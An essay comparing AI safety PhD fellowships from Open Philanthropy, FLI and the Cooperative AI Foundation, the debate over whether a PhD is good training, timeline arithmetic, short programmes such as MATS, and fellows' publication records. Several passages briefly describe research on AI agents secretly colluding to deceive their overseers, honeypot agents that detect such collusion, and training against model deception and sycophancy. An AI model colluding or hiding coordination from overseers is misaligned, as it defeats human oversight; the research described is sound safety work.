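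This project does not meet FLI's criteria because it closely resembles the recidivism example. To qualify, the student would need to apply the mathematics to a danger that FLI recognises. For instance, a company might have several AI monitors check a powerful system's work in sequence, and the student could study how small errors at each stage add up. But the project would then be about oversight, and hiring would only be a convenient place to test it.

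In Open Philanthropy's 2020 round, a strong fairness researcher who cared about AI's long-term effects had a real chance of winning a fellowship. Under its later, stricter wording, the same student would have needed a convincing link to catastrophic risk. By then, Open Philanthropy and FLI had more similar criteria and differed mostly in what they required after the award. An Open Philanthropy fellow could change topics freely, while an FLI fellow must keep working on existential safety.

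FLI may be less strict in practice than its written definition suggests. Its page of fellows' results presents eleven papers from the Jinesis AI Lab as AI safety papers. The lab is run by Zhijing Jin, a 2022 fellow who is now an assistant professor at the University of Toronto. Some of the papers fit the definition well, including one on making language models safer, but others are about political bias in language models and how content moderation differs between countries. It is hard to see how those would qualify without a further argument. However, most of the papers date from 2025 and many have other lead authors, so the list is better evidence of what research FLI is happy to associate itself with than of what it would pay a student to do.

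### The adviser requirement

FLI funds a student who meets its definition only if the student has an adviser who can confirm that they will support the student's research on AI existential safety. *Welcome to apply the 2024 Vitalik Buterin Fellowships in AI*, a notice on the Effective Altruism Forum by people who were part of the fellowship, quotes the details. Students with several advisers need confirmation from all of them, and a student who changes adviser needs it from the new one for the funding to continue.

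FLI is more lenient with first-year students because some departments have them rotate between research groups before they choose an adviser. These students need only an "existence proof", meaning one professor's confirmation that they would support the work.

Even when FLI pays for a fellow, a professor who wants papers on computer vision may get them from that fellow. The rule asks for a commitment in advance, which should at least reveal the professors who would refuse.

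FLI checks the student's commitment as well. According to Granted's copy of the call that closed in November 2025, applicants had to write a research statement of up to three pages, with their reasons for being interested in existential safety, a technical specification of the research, and an argument that the work would reduce the risk from advanced AI. FLI interviewed those it shortlisted. Fellows must send a progress report of about a page every summer to show they are still eligible.

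To help students find suitable professors, FLI maintains a public list of academics interested in AI safety. When it launched the fellowships in 2021, it also promised shortlisted candidates an information session about research groups suited to this work. One of its application reviewers praised the list in *An appraisal of the Future of Life Institute AI existential risk program*, writing that students had previously relied on hard-to-find spreadsheets. The reviewer thought most of the applications were outstanding but noticed that they came mainly from a handful of universities.

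The winners are similarly concentrated, with eleven of the seventeen PhD fellows on FLI's list at Berkeley, Oxford or Stanford. The adviser rule may contribute to this, since a student whose department has no sympathetic professor cannot accept the money. But Open Philanthropy had no such rule and its fellows were concentrated too, so the rule is probably not the main cause.

### Benson-Tilsen's objection

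Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, an alignment researcher who posts as TsviBT, doubts that an adviser's confirmation is worth much. He argued this on LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers debate their work, in a discussion about funding that began with a post from MATS, a short research programme that pairs newcomers with experienced AI safety researchers. The post, *Talent Needs in Technical AI Safety* (yams, Jones and colleagues, 2024), drew on 31 interviews with people in the field. It reported that funders of independent researchers wanted more proposals in a few established directions and were less interested in speculative new ones. MATS has since retitled the post *Talent needs of technical AI safety teams*.

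Benson-Tilsen thought these funders should do the opposite. He believed most existing work avoided the hardest parts of alignment because other problems were easier to study. He wanted funders to support talented newcomers for about three years, with little evaluation, while they worked on these core difficulties in their own way.

Ryan Kidd, who co-wrote the post, replied that this sounded a lot like funding more exploratory PhDs. Kidd could recommend grants through Manifund, a charitable funding platform, and offered to consider applications from students who wanted to do such a PhD. A PhD student with a hands-off adviser can work on almost anything for three to five years, and Kidd thought guaranteed funding, such as an FLI fellowship, reduced the risk that others would steer the research. Students worried about drifting from their original aims could work from one of the AI safety offices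 in cities such as Berkeley, Boston and London.

Benson-Tilsen answered that this would work only for students who could ignore the opinions of everyone around them, including their adviser and funder. Advisers want their students to publish well-recognised papers and get good jobs, because other academics judge advisers partly by their students' success. Students are judged by their publications too, so both have an incentive to choose problems that reviewers already understand and can assess quickly. Even if no one forbids the harder work, a student may avoid it because another project will produce a conference paper by May, while the harder one may produce nothing for two years.

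His solution was for funders to say explicitly that they would not judge success this way. They would tell students that the money was for finding new approaches to the core problems of alignment, and that no journal, conference or professor could yet assess such work. Students could still try to impress academics, but they should understand that this was separate from what the funder was paying for.

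In *Talent Needs in Technical AI Safety*, he also applied the argument to FLI's rules. He called the adviser requirement "extremely reasonable (even necessary)" but still thought it a major problem, because professors have an incentive to promise support to get a funded student. He knew something about roughly a dozen of the professors on FLI's list, and guessed that one or two of them would be happy to supervise a truly exploratory PhD. He objected to the technical specification too, because people can't specify an approach they haven't found yet.

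Another participant was somewhat more optimistic about the professors. They would recommend three or four people on FLI's list, provided that each agreed at the start that the student could publish little or nothing. They thought another ten or so were not obviously terrible choices. But the participant thought that most of the others had written nothing to suggest they knew what the core problems were, and that PhDs under almost all of them made little sense for a funder seeking new approaches. Such PhDs made more sense if the aim was gradual progress on existing approaches and a respectable list of publications.

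Kidd was not convinced that removing the academic constraints would be enough. Even with much more money, he was unsure about giving young researchers stipends for one to three years with no questions asked, because they might lack good mentors, useful feedback, research support or access to the most capable AI models. Nobody in the discussion took up the suggested wording for funders.

Benson-Tilsen admitted that his estimate of one or two professors was a guess about people he knew slightly. The argument about incentives depends instead on his low opinion of mainstream alignment research. If experiments on current language models are useful, a student who drifts towards them in order to publish has not wasted the fellowship. But Benson-Tilsen believes those experiments miss the real problem, in which case FLI could pay for a whole class of successful academics and get very little of what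 it wanted.

FLI could adopt his wording without spending more or giving up its adviser rule, and an ambitious student might be glad to have it in writing. But the wording would not change what universities look for when they hire, so a student who wanted to become a professor would still have to publish.

### What counts as cooperative AI

The Cooperative AI Foundation has a narrower subject than FLI but requires less agreement about the danger. In its call for the 2025 class, it invited students with a specific interest in "multi-agent/cooperation problems involving AI systems". Such problems typically involve several AI agents, or several people and at least one AI agent.

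The foundation usually rejects work on aligning one AI system with one person, even though that involves two agents. This excludes much of the research that Open Philanthropy and FLI wanted. A student who studies whether a language model is lying to its user would qualify with both, but would probably need to add more agents to the project to qualify for the foundation's funding.

Groups of AI systems merit separate study because they could cause harm even if alignment research made each system do exactly what its owner wanted. Two companies' pricing systems might learn to keep prices high together. Two countries' military systems might escalate a minor incident into a war by responding to each other's moves.

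For the same reason, the foundation is most interested in agents with different objectives. It thinks the most important cooperation failures happen between them, so it scores research lower on impact if all the agents share a goal. It also distinguishes "AI for cooperation", which is in scope, from "cooperation for AI". A tool that helps countries negotiate a climate treaty could qualify, but a study of how AI companies might work together to build safer systems would not necessarily qualify.

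A proposal must also aim to contribute to AI development that benefits society. The foundation interprets this as a test of scale and is especially keen on work with a clear path to a very large positive effect. Its examples include AI tools for collective decision-making that could serve vast populations, and research on avoiding the most severe conflicts involving AI systems. It considers coordination between autonomous vehicles too narrow. FLI also excludes vehicle safety, but it requires the harm to be existential, whereas the Cooperative AI Foundation will accept a large benefit to democracy.

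The foundation also wants the work to remain relevant as AI changes. It is less interested in research that relies on features of current systems that it expects to disappear, or in theory that is unlikely to apply to real advanced systems because its assumptions are too restrictive.

The subject has stayed much the same while the funding has shrunk. The 2026 call, as reproduced in *PhD Fellowship, Cooperative AI (2026)*, again covered multi-agent and cooperation problems. *Apply to the Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship by November 16th* referred students to the biographies of the 2025 fellows and the foundation's general grant call for examples of suitable topics. A version of the grant call on Granted gives high priority to understanding and evaluating the capabilities and tendencies of AI systems that affect cooperation. The current call, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *2027 Cooperative AI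 PhD Fellowship*, is for current and prospective PhD students researching cooperative AI.

Fellows under the first call could drop their original proposals as long as they stayed within the subject. The foundation planned to contact universities to check enrolment and existing funding, but did not ask for an adviser's promise to support the topic.

### Projects the foundation has funded

The projects vary widely in how closely they relate to AI safety. Aashiq Muhamed, a 2026 fellow at Carnegie Mellon University, studies collusion between AI agents. Researchers usually look for collusion in what agents do, but agents might hide it, so Muhamed is building benchmarks that also probe the internal mechanisms behind collusive reasoning. His project would probably qualify at FLI as well, since agents that secretly coordinate could deceive the people overseeing them.

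Another member of that class plans to build a simulated research and development environment with many AI agents, along with tools for overseeing them. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation, the tools will include "honeypot" agents, decoys that probe for patterns of collusion. The project would be clearly useful to a company that runs large teams of AI agents.

Carter Blair, of the 2025 class, works on collective decision-making. He develops AI systems to support forums where members of the public discuss policy, and he uses democratic methods to give more people a say in how developers align AI. His work on democratic methods is alignment research in a broad sense, though FLI might ask how it would prevent a catastrophe.

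Claude Formanek, also of the 2025 class, studies how agents can learn to cooperate from existing data, without practising together, which would be useful where live experiments are impractical. The Cooperative AI Foundation's description of the project does not mention safety, and researchers in this area often give all the agents a common goal, a setting the foundation considers less important. His selection suggests that the foundation treats its preferences as factors to weigh rather than strict rules.

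### The case for a subject that does not require agreement about risk

Students can do useful work on cooperative AI while disagreeing about existential risk. Alistair Letcher, a 2026 fellow at Oxford, thinks aligning the owners of AI with everyone else is more pressing than aligning AI with humanity. A funder that required a statement about existential risk might have deterred him, but his views do not make his research on multi-agent learning less useful.

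This openness lets the foundation recruit from established fields. Its fellows include game theorists, a statistician, a cognitive scientist and researchers who study how people use computers. Many have skills that a small community of people worried about AI catastrophe might take years to develop. They also have less reason to exaggerate their beliefs, because the foundation does not base funding on those beliefs.

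Funding a subject that academics already recognise also reduces the problem Benson-Tilsen identified. If an adviser works on cooperation between AI agents, the student can satisfy the adviser and the funder with the same paper. Vincent Conitzer, who runs a cooperative AI laboratory at Carnegie Mellon, supervises two of the 2025 fellows, and Jakob Foerster of Oxford supervises two of the 2026 fellows. Both already know the subject. However, students may stay close to what such groups already do, which Benson-Tilsen wanted to avoid.

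The worry is that a funder could support many people whose work fits the description of a subject but contributes little to safety. Prerna Ravi, a 2026 fellow at MIT, studies how AI can support group discussion and collaboration, with uses in education, creative work and collective decisions. Better group decisions might eventually help society govern AI, but that depends on many intermediate steps, and the same research could instead produce a better classroom tool.

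In their published biographies, a substantial minority of the fellows do not present their research as a contribution to AI safety. Ten of the sixteen 2025 fellows mention AI safety or the alignment of AI systems, not counting the names of laboratories and programmes. In 2026 six of the fourteen do, or seven if Michelle Si's work on "preference alignment" counts. That is a little over half of all the fellows. The count probably understates how relevant the fellows' work is to safety, because Muhamed uses neither term and his project is among the most relevant.

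This would be a failure only if the foundation's goal were safety in FLI's sense. The foundation wants the large-scale consequences of advanced AI to be good for humanity, and a tool that helped millions of people reach agreement would serve that goal even if it did nothing to prevent extinction. A donor who cares mainly about existential risk should expect a smaller share of the fellows to work on that risk.

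### What each rule gains and loses

FLI's definition makes it harder to spend safety money on ordinary machine learning, and Open Philanthropy had no equivalent protection. A student who wants to build a better image generator cannot qualify just by expressing concern about the future. FLI can also use the summer report to check regularly whether a fellow has drifted into unrelated work.

But a strict definition also rewards applicants who know how to tailor a proposal to it. Two students could propose identical experiments on how language models store facts, and the one who added a persuasive paragraph about detecting deception would have a better chance at FLI. The interview and the technical specification should help identify some applicants who have only learned the vocabulary, but they are less useful for identifying a capable student who understands the argument and does not intend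 to act on it.

A related problem is that funders find it hard to evaluate applicants with little track record in a neglected area. TsviBT has suggested asking applicants for "proof of novel work", meaning evidence that they have already done something in that area that others have not. This is harder to fake than enthusiasm, but it would suit a third-year student with a side project better than someone applying straight from an undergraduate degree, whom FLI also wants to reach.

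A subject boundary like the Cooperative AI Foundation's is easier to check, since a reviewer can usually tell from a summary whether a project involves several agents. But it can exclude a single-agent project that is more valuable than some of the projects that qualify.

Wrongly rejecting a project does more harm when the student has few other sources of money. FLI's exclusions probably do little harm, because someone working on fairness or image generation can try for a government fellowship, a corporate award or a professor's grant. FLI also never claimed that such work was worthless. A student with an unusual theory of alignment has fewer alternatives, and may also have trouble finding an adviser who will agree to the project. The project would fit FLI's definition, but the student might not meet the adviser requirement.

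## The dispute over whether a PhD is the right training

Open Philanthropy, FLI and the Cooperative AI Foundation disagreed about how to choose fellows, but all three paid for PhDs. Many people in AI safety doubt that a PhD is the right training. A PhD takes about five years, while research programmes lasting a few months now offer mentoring. Some forecasters also expect AI to outperform human researchers before a student starting next autumn could graduate.

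### Gleave's case for the PhD

Adam Gleave, of Open Philanthropy's 2022 class, defended the value of a PhD in a March 2024 essay written with Ortega and McGowan. The three explain that the opinions are mainly Gleave's. He thought newcomers to AI safety undervalued PhDs. People in the field were often surprised to hear that he was doing one, and more surprised that he enjoyed it.

Gleave's argument concerns what he called "research leads", who come up with research ideas, discard the bad ones and decide what to do when results come in. Leads need to be competent programmers or mathematicians, but their distinguishing skill is developing a research agenda of their own. Gleave considered this skill one of the main shortages in AI safety. He didn't think most people in the field should do a PhD. Someone who wants to be an excellent research engineer will learn faster on a good engineering team,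 and a doctorate is of limited use in communications or operations.

Gleave's main argument is that mentors give faster feedback than experiments do. Testing an idea by experiment can easily take six months, whereas an experienced mentor can often tell immediately whether it is promising. Over a five-year PhD, a student who finishes a project every six months gets ten results, but could get about 250 opinions by bringing a mentor a new idea every week. Those opinions can be wrong, and a student who hears only one adviser's may pick up that adviser's blind spots. Gleave therefore advised students to learn how as many good researchers as possible think, including postdocs and senior students. Students are becoming research leads when they start to disagree with their adviser for good reasons.

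He also liked the academic incentives that worried Benson-Tilsen, because universities expect students to produce their own ideas and advisers benefit when their students do well. Three to five years of funding is long enough to try two or more ambitious research agendas.

Independent researchers escape the pressures of academia, but by default they have no mentor and no colleagues. Gleave thought that most people need at least an hour with a mentor every other week and that few good researchers can spare that much time for someone outside their own group. He made a partial exception for fields where experiments produce results quickly, such as some interpretability research.

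Engineers at companies and non-profits work with colleagues and learn to run experiments well. But their managers usually set the agenda, so they get little practice at choosing what to test. Gleave added that most research leads at AI companies seem to have PhDs. That does not by itself show that a PhD is better training, because companies have long recruited researchers from PhD programmes, and universities try to admit people who are already good at research.

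### What he conceded, and what his critics added

Gleave accepted most of the common criticisms of PhDs but argued that the alternatives were usually worse. Supervision varies a lot, and graduate students' mental health is notoriously bad, though he suspected that independent researchers fared no better. A PhD also takes around five years, which makes it unattractive to anyone who expects transformative AI within that time.

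Gleave's most important concession was that a PhD does very little to teach students whether a project's result would matter for safety. It teaches them to predict whether the project will work, and then to make it work. He advised students to learn to judge safety relevance through AI safety conferences, shared offices and internships, unless their department already had people who cared about alignment. Open Philanthropy's retreats and FLI's requirement for a written argument about risk both address this gap, so a fellowship could improve a PhD as well as pay for it.

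One critic commented that Gleave and colleagues had left out the main objection, that many PhDs teach people to do research badly. In the critic's view, students learn poor methods of inference and an obscure writing style, become possessive about ideas, and sometimes have an incentive to commit fraud. The critic thought almost any other job would be better preparation unless the adviser was honest and very good.

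A defender of PhDs agreed that such laboratories exist and told applicants to ask an adviser's current students hard questions. But the defender argued that even a mediocre PhD teaches some useful habits, such as comparing a method with a baseline, repeating a run with different random seeds and reporting confidence intervals. The defender often found these habits missing from the work of AI safety researchers who had neither a PhD nor close mentoring. The defender also said that most people with flawed advisers had turned out fine, but acknowledged that this might be because universities had chosen good people to begin with.

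A commenter with a PhD in cognitive psychology and neuroscience agreed that students learn and practise developing and evaluating research programmes, but guessed that this usually takes less than 1% of their working time. If so, few students get close to 250 useful opinions from a mentor. Another participant expected AI companies to train many more alignment researchers than universities would, because OpenAI and Anthropic often hire people without doctorates and give them some mentoring. One person who joined OpenAI without an undergraduate degree was mentored by their manager and had plenty of time to explore their own directions, but warned others not to generalise from an unusual case.

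### The timing argument with numbers

Gleave wrote that someone with a ten-year timeframe could train for five years and still contribute for another five. A commenter objected that when people say AI will "probably" arrive within ten years, they mean it could come in nine years or in one, and if it came in one, the student would have contributed nothing. The commenter concluded that many people with this view should start research as soon as possible.

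Someone else replied that research does not have to be useful in every possible future. If a PhD made a person's research three times as good, it could be worth having half as much time to do it. They found a factor of three plausible because the best research is worth so much more than typical research.

Suppose someone who starts now produces one unit of useful safety research a year, someone who does a five-year PhD first produces three units a year afterwards, and human research stops being useful when transformative AI arrives in *T* years. Starting now gives *T* units, and the PhD gives 3 × (*T* − 5), or nothing if *T* is less than five. The two are equal when *T* is 7.5.

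The table gives expected output over a 40-year working life under three assumptions about when AI arrives. In the last column, the student also produces half a unit a year during the PhD.

| When transformative AI arrives | Start now | PhD, no safety research until the end | PhD, half the time on safety research |
|---|---|---|---|
| In exactly ten years | 10.0 | 15.0 | 17.5 |
| Within ten years, with every date equally likely | 5.0 | 3.8 | 5.6 |
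| With a 50% chance in any ten-year period | 13.5 | 27.9 | 30.0 |

The second row supports the objection. If AI is certain to arrive within ten years but could come at any time in that period, the PhD goes from a clear gain to a loss.

But the commenter's own example was closer to the third row, with even odds of catastrophe in the first ten years and a long tail after that. In that case the PhD is better by about two to one, a bigger margin than if AI arrives in exactly ten years. Half of the possible futures last longer than a decade, and in those a better researcher has many years to use the training. So the case for skipping the PhD depends on how likely AI is to arrive in the next few years, not on uncertainty about the date in itself. If the chance is the same every year, starting now is better only when there is at least a 50% chance of arrival in the first 3.2 years.

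The last column reflects another comment on the essay, that PhD students spend most of their time on research and can do safety research for the degree. This puts the PhD ahead again in the second row. Under these assumptions, a student who did as much useful safety work during the PhD as outside it would never do worse by enrolling. Half as much is probably a fair guess for someone who follows Gleave's advice, because he thought it fine to spend the first year or two learning on other people's projects, including ones unrelated to safety.

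The factor of three is the weakest part of the calculation, because nobody has measured it and people who start now also improve. If they became twice as productive after five years of work, they would produce 15 units in the first row, the same as someone whose PhD had nothing to do with safety. One commenter thought five years as a research engineer taught research skills about as well as most PhDs, and probably somewhat better. On that view, the PhD has no advantage to offset the delay.

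### The short research programmes

Gleave thought mentors' time was scarce outside a PhD. One commenter countered that MATS kept adding good mentors every six months. Another replied that these mentors help for only a few months, whereas good research judgement probably takes years to develop.

MATS will next run for twelve weeks from January 2027, mainly in Berkeley and London, according to its call for applications. Fellows can expect at least an hour a week with their mentor, double Gleave's minimum, according to MATS's *Autumn 2026* page. Anthropic runs a four-month programme in which its researchers pitch project ideas and fellows choose among them. The stipend is $3,850 a week, according to the University of Chicago's *Anthropic Fellows Program* page. OpenAI (2026) is running its own pilot programme until February 2027 and has announced a monthly stipend without giving the amount.

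| | MATS | Anthropic Fellows Program | OpenAI Safety Fellowship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 10 to 12 weeks, with a possible extension of 6 to 12 months | 4 months | Just under 5 months |
| Stipend | $6,400 a month, then $7,680 in the extension; housing and meals in the main programme | $3,850 a week | Monthly; amount not given |
| Computing budget | Up to $16,000 a month | About $15,000 a month | Included; amount not given |
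| Entry requirements | Age 18 or over; no AI safety experience needed | No PhD, machine learning experience or papers needed | Research ability put ahead of credentials |
| Reported outcomes | 631 alumni; 75% of those who finished before 2026 work in AI safety or security | More than 200 fellows; over 65% have published their work and over 35% of past fellows joined Anthropic | None yet |

These programmes pay far more than a PhD. The MATS stipend works out at $76,800 a year, nearly double the $40,000 that Open Philanthropy and FLI offered. An Anthropic fellow earns about $67,000 in four months, more than a doctoral fellow receives in a year and a half.

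People without credentials can apply, but getting in isn't easy. The main technical requirement for Anthropic's fellowship is strong Python programming, according to USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026). About 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 round of MATS, which made about 120 offers, or one for every 18 applicants. The Cooperative AI Foundation's 2026 class was roughly as selective.

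MATS can also last longer than its headline length. MATS told prospective applicants that about three-quarters of fellows go on to the extension, which accounts for about 60% of the time fellows spend in the programme. Someone who gets the longest extension has about fifteen months of funded, increasingly independent research. This is still much shorter than a PhD, but long enough to try a second project if the first fails.

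Many people do both a PhD and a program like MATS. In a 2024 MATS survey, 20% of the alumni who replied already had a PhD. One alumnus had returned to a PhD at Imperial College London and was trying to turn an idea from MATS into a thesis project, while another had paused a PhD to join Anthropic. A PhD student who spends a summer at MATS gets some of the practice in thinking about safety that Gleave said universities fail to provide. However, one alumnus reported that leaving for unrelated work had slightly strained relations with their supervisor.

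### How far to trust the outcome figures

Alumni who are doing well in AI safety have more reason to answer a survey about it than those who left the field, so the results could greatly overstate how many stayed. In the 2024 survey, 46% of the alumni replied, and 78% of those 72 people were working on alignment, either in a job or independently. The share among all alumni would also be 78% if those who did not reply were just as likely to work on alignment, but 63% if half of them did and 36% if none did.

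A later survey, from the third quarter of 2025, shows the problem more directly. MATS warned that the 123 respondents had chosen to take part and were mostly engaged, successful alumni, and told readers to treat the results as an upper bound. About 95% of the 106 respondents included in the table of results by cohort worked at an AI safety organisation, while MATS advertises a figure of 75% for everyone who finished before 2026. The two figures may use different definitions, and the commentary on the survey gives a lower range than the table, but self-selection would produce a gap in this direction.

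In the same survey, alumni described how MATS had helped them. MATS concluded that professional connections and a stronger CV mattered most, but by its own count, alumni mentioned research or technical skill most often (32 times), followed by a stronger CV (30) and connections (24). These counts suggest that the alumni it helped found MATS about equally useful as training and as a credential.

Christopher Clay used LinkedIn profiles rather than a survey to study 647 alumni of nine programmes, including MATS and several that mainly train people for policy work. He estimated that the sample included between a third and a half of the programmes' alumni.

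Clay found that 21.5% of the people in his dataset had done at least one other such fellowship. About 12% had done one before the programme he was looking at, and 11% had done one after. He thought doing another one afterwards was inefficient, since all nine programmes were meant to lead directly to a job. A commenter disagreed, arguing that some people need three months of funding and mentoring to change career and others need six. Among MATS alumni, 6.9% did another fellowship afterwards, compared with a fifth of those from ERA, another research programme.

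Clay's preliminary estimate was that 80% of alumni of short programmes were still working in AI safety, most of them at non-profits. When a commenter asked how many had gone to frontier AI companies, he estimated 4.5%, or around 30 people, excluding those explicitly on safety teams. This suggests few alumni end up building more capable AI, but the figure is rough because Clay produced his career statistics quickly, using AI tools and his own judgement, without a formal definition of AI safety work.

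Using LinkedIn also introduces bias. Clay found 218 MATS alumni when MATS was reporting 446. Some of the missing people may have left AI safety and dropped MATS from their profiles because it no longer helped them, which would make the 80% figure too high. Others may be senior enough in the field not to need to list MATS, which would make the figure too low.

Even if all these numbers were accurate, they would not settle the argument with Gleave, because they measure whether people got jobs in AI safety and he was asking who learns to set a research agenda. The founders are better evidence on that. MATS reports that 10% of its alumni have co-founded active AI safety start-ups, and one respondent to the 2024 survey wrote that Apollo Research, a safety laboratory, would not exist without the programme. Some people clearly do become research leads this way, but 20% of the respondents to that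 survey already had doctorates, so MATS was not responsible for all of their training.

### If AI matches the best researchers in 2027

Gleave's essay focused on timeframes of five and ten years, but the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, now expects a much earlier date. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. The update also gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

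Lifland and colleagues' main evidence came from METR, which evaluates AI models. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From these figures, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of their model had implied a less than 4% chance of this by November 2026.

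On that forecast, almost any training comes too late. A student who began a PhD in autumn 2027 would finish in about 2032, and even the next MATS programme ends in April 2027. If the chance of AI surpassing all human experts were 50% each year from 2027, then on the assumptions used above, starting research now would produce 1.4 units of research, while a PhD with no safety research until the end would produce 0.14.

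The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives much later dates. In April and May 2026, the institute asked a panel when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree this had happened before 2100. Assuming it would happen, the median expert's date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters, who have excellent forecasting records, gave a median of 2047.

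If the probability is spread evenly between those dates and research is counted from the start of 2027, starting now yields about 27 units and doing the PhD first yields about 66. The potential gain from a PhD in the slow scenario is about 30 times the potential loss in the fast one. Someone who thought the two forecasts equally likely should therefore still choose the PhD, unless they valued a unit of research in the fast scenario at more than about 30 units in the slow one. They might do so because, if AI surpasses human researchers within a year or two, there will be very little time to make those systems safe, and each piece of useful work could matter a great deal.

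There are also good reasons to think the panel's dates are too late for this purpose. AI could replace safety researchers long before it could replace the best professionals in every office job. The panel also answered before most of the evidence that persuaded Lifland and colleagues was available. Its experts expected the best AI at the end of 2026 to complete software tasks of about 3.4 hours with 80% reliability, but METR had already measured 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey closed.

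The forecasts change quickly compared with the length of a PhD. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* records that Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, both of the AI Futures Project, moved their dates later during 2025, then brought them forward in 2026. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had barely changed. Someone who accepted a PhD place in 2025 because the dates were getting later would have seen them come forward again by the second year. This favours arrangements that are easy to leave, such as a PhD that a student can pause, over a plan that depends on one date being right.

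### Which research skills remain scarce

AI agents can already do some alignment research that people would otherwise train for years to do. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave agents ten measurable problems in small language models, such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong). Five agents worked on each problem in parallel. They read the literature, proposed a training method, tried it for about half an hour on one chip, and used the score to choose what to try next.

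For comparison, the researchers collected 30 ideas from 28 people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety, covering seven of the problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour, and the people received $150. Giving the agents a human idea to start from did not improve their results.

Chen and colleagues acknowledged that the contest was uneven. Each person had up to eight hours to develop an idea and no chance to revise it after seeing a result, while the agents' figure was the best of about 150 attempts. But agents can make 150 attempts cheaply, which is a real advantage over a graduate student. Chen and colleagues proposed that people choose or build the tests, agents search for methods that do well on them, and people refine what the agents find.

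Choosing the tests is close to the work of Gleave's research lead, so the result could make that role more valuable. That depends on whether AI can also judge which research is worth doing. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested this in *TASTE* with 92 pairs of AI safety proposals. They asked experienced researchers which proposal in each pair was better, had them discuss their disagreements, and kept the pairs on which the researchers felt confident. The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the same proposal as the researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for another experienced researcher.

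This suggests that judgement is still scarce, though 92 pairs is a small test and may not have shown the best judgement of either the researchers or the model. A commenter on *TASTE* calculated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and noted that the model had used few tokens and apparently had no access to web search.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) supports the same conclusion with far more data. It had six models write more than 90,000 research proposals from the literature available in 2025, and compared them with what researchers published in 2026. The models proposed the subjects and general methods that researchers went on to pursue, but rarely the concrete approaches. When experts rated the work without knowing which proposals came from AI, the AI proposals trailed the human papers most on their chance of success.

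The agents that Chen and colleagues tested had an easier task in one respect, because they received a score after each attempt. AI may therefore be good at research judgement when an experiment can quickly show which idea is better, but weaker at choosing which projects are worth the effort.

Gleave said that a PhD mainly trains people to predict whether a project will work, and does little to teach them to answer the harder question of whether a successful project would make AI safer. AI agents can now cheaply test whether a project works when a benchmark can score the result. The case for paying for doctorates therefore now depends more on what a fellowship adds to the degree, such as mentors and colleagues who think about that harder question every week.

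## What the fellows published, and where

In 2020 Ryan Carey warned that Open Philanthropy's fellows might take the money and continue the research they were already doing. He seems to have been mostly right about the first class. From 2018 to 2022, five of its seven members led 14 papers between them, and only four were on a topic Open Philanthropy had suggested. Aditi Raghunathan led all four, and she was working on that topic before she won the fellowship.

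Later fellows led many more safety papers, some of them widely known. But most of these fellows were already interested in safety when the funders chose them, so their papers are better evidence that the funders selected well than that anyone changed direction.

### How to count the papers

Free citation data are too patchy to identify each fellow's three most cited papers. Rankless' *Dan Hendrycks*, a profile of the 2020 fellow that draws on the open database OpenAlex, credits him with 104 papers and about 15,100 citations in total. OpenAlex has indexed only 12 of those papers, with 625 citations, so choosing his top three from that database would mean ignoring nearly nine-tenths of his papers.

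A simpler rule is to include every paper with the fellow as first author that appeared in the award year or the next four years. Most fellows could expect at most about five years of funding. In machine learning, the first author has usually done most of the work, so this rule excludes papers to which the fellow contributed little. A preprint and its published version count as one paper.

Each paper can then be sorted by topic into one of five categories. Three are the broad headings under which Open Philanthropy grouped its suggestions: reward learning, reliability and interpretability. Reliability, for example, included calibration (getting a system to judge its own uncertainty accurately) and safety while a system is still learning. The other two are "other safety", for work on preventing serious harm from AI that fits none of the three, and "not safety". The funder, now called Coefficient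 Giving, describes 21 research areas in its later call for technical safety research, so "other safety" has become more necessary over time.

The rule has some faults. Theorists often list authors alphabetically, so the first name doesn't show who contributed most. Papers from the year of the award also tend to describe work the fellow did before receiving it.

### The first class

The table applies the rule to five members of the 2018 class. Their records come from two computer science bibliographies, ML Anthology (*Raghunathan, Aditi*, *Brown, Noam* and *Maddison, Chris J*) and dblp (*Michael Janner* and *Felix Berkenkamp*). NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR are the three leading machine learning conferences, and AAAI is a broader AI conference.

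| Fellow | Papers led, 2018 to 2022 | Where they appeared | Topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aditi Raghunathan | 4 | ICLR, NeurIPS, ICML, an ICML workshop | Reliability |
| Michael Janner | 5 | NeurIPS (3), ICLR, ICML | Not safety |
| Noam Brown | 4 | NeurIPS (2), ICML, AAAI | Not safety |
| Felix Berkenkamp | 1 | Journal of Machine Learning Research | Not safety |
| Chris Maddison | 0 | | Unclassified |

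The rule classifies only four of the 51 PhD students whom Open Philanthropy and FLI have funded, so this is a very small sample. Maddison, who led no papers in the period, is among the unclassified. Two 2018 fellows are missing from the table. Including Ruth Fong would probably raise the share of safety papers, since she was studying interpretability when Open Philanthropy chose her, while including Jon Gauthier, who was modelling how people learn language, would probably lower it. ML Anthology also omits general science journals, where Brown published some of his poker research.

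Three of the 14 papers appeared in 2018, too early for the fellowship to have influenced them much. Two of the other 11 are on safety. Under FLI's stricter definition, even Raghunathan's robustness papers might not count as safety research.

The rule understates Berkenkamp's safety work. The one paper he led was about Bayesian optimisation, a way of finding good settings for a system in few trials, but in the same years he co-authored four papers on safe learning or exploration, one of Open Philanthropy's reliability topics. Counting him as a safety researcher would bring the total to two of the five fellows, and both would have been doing this work when they applied.

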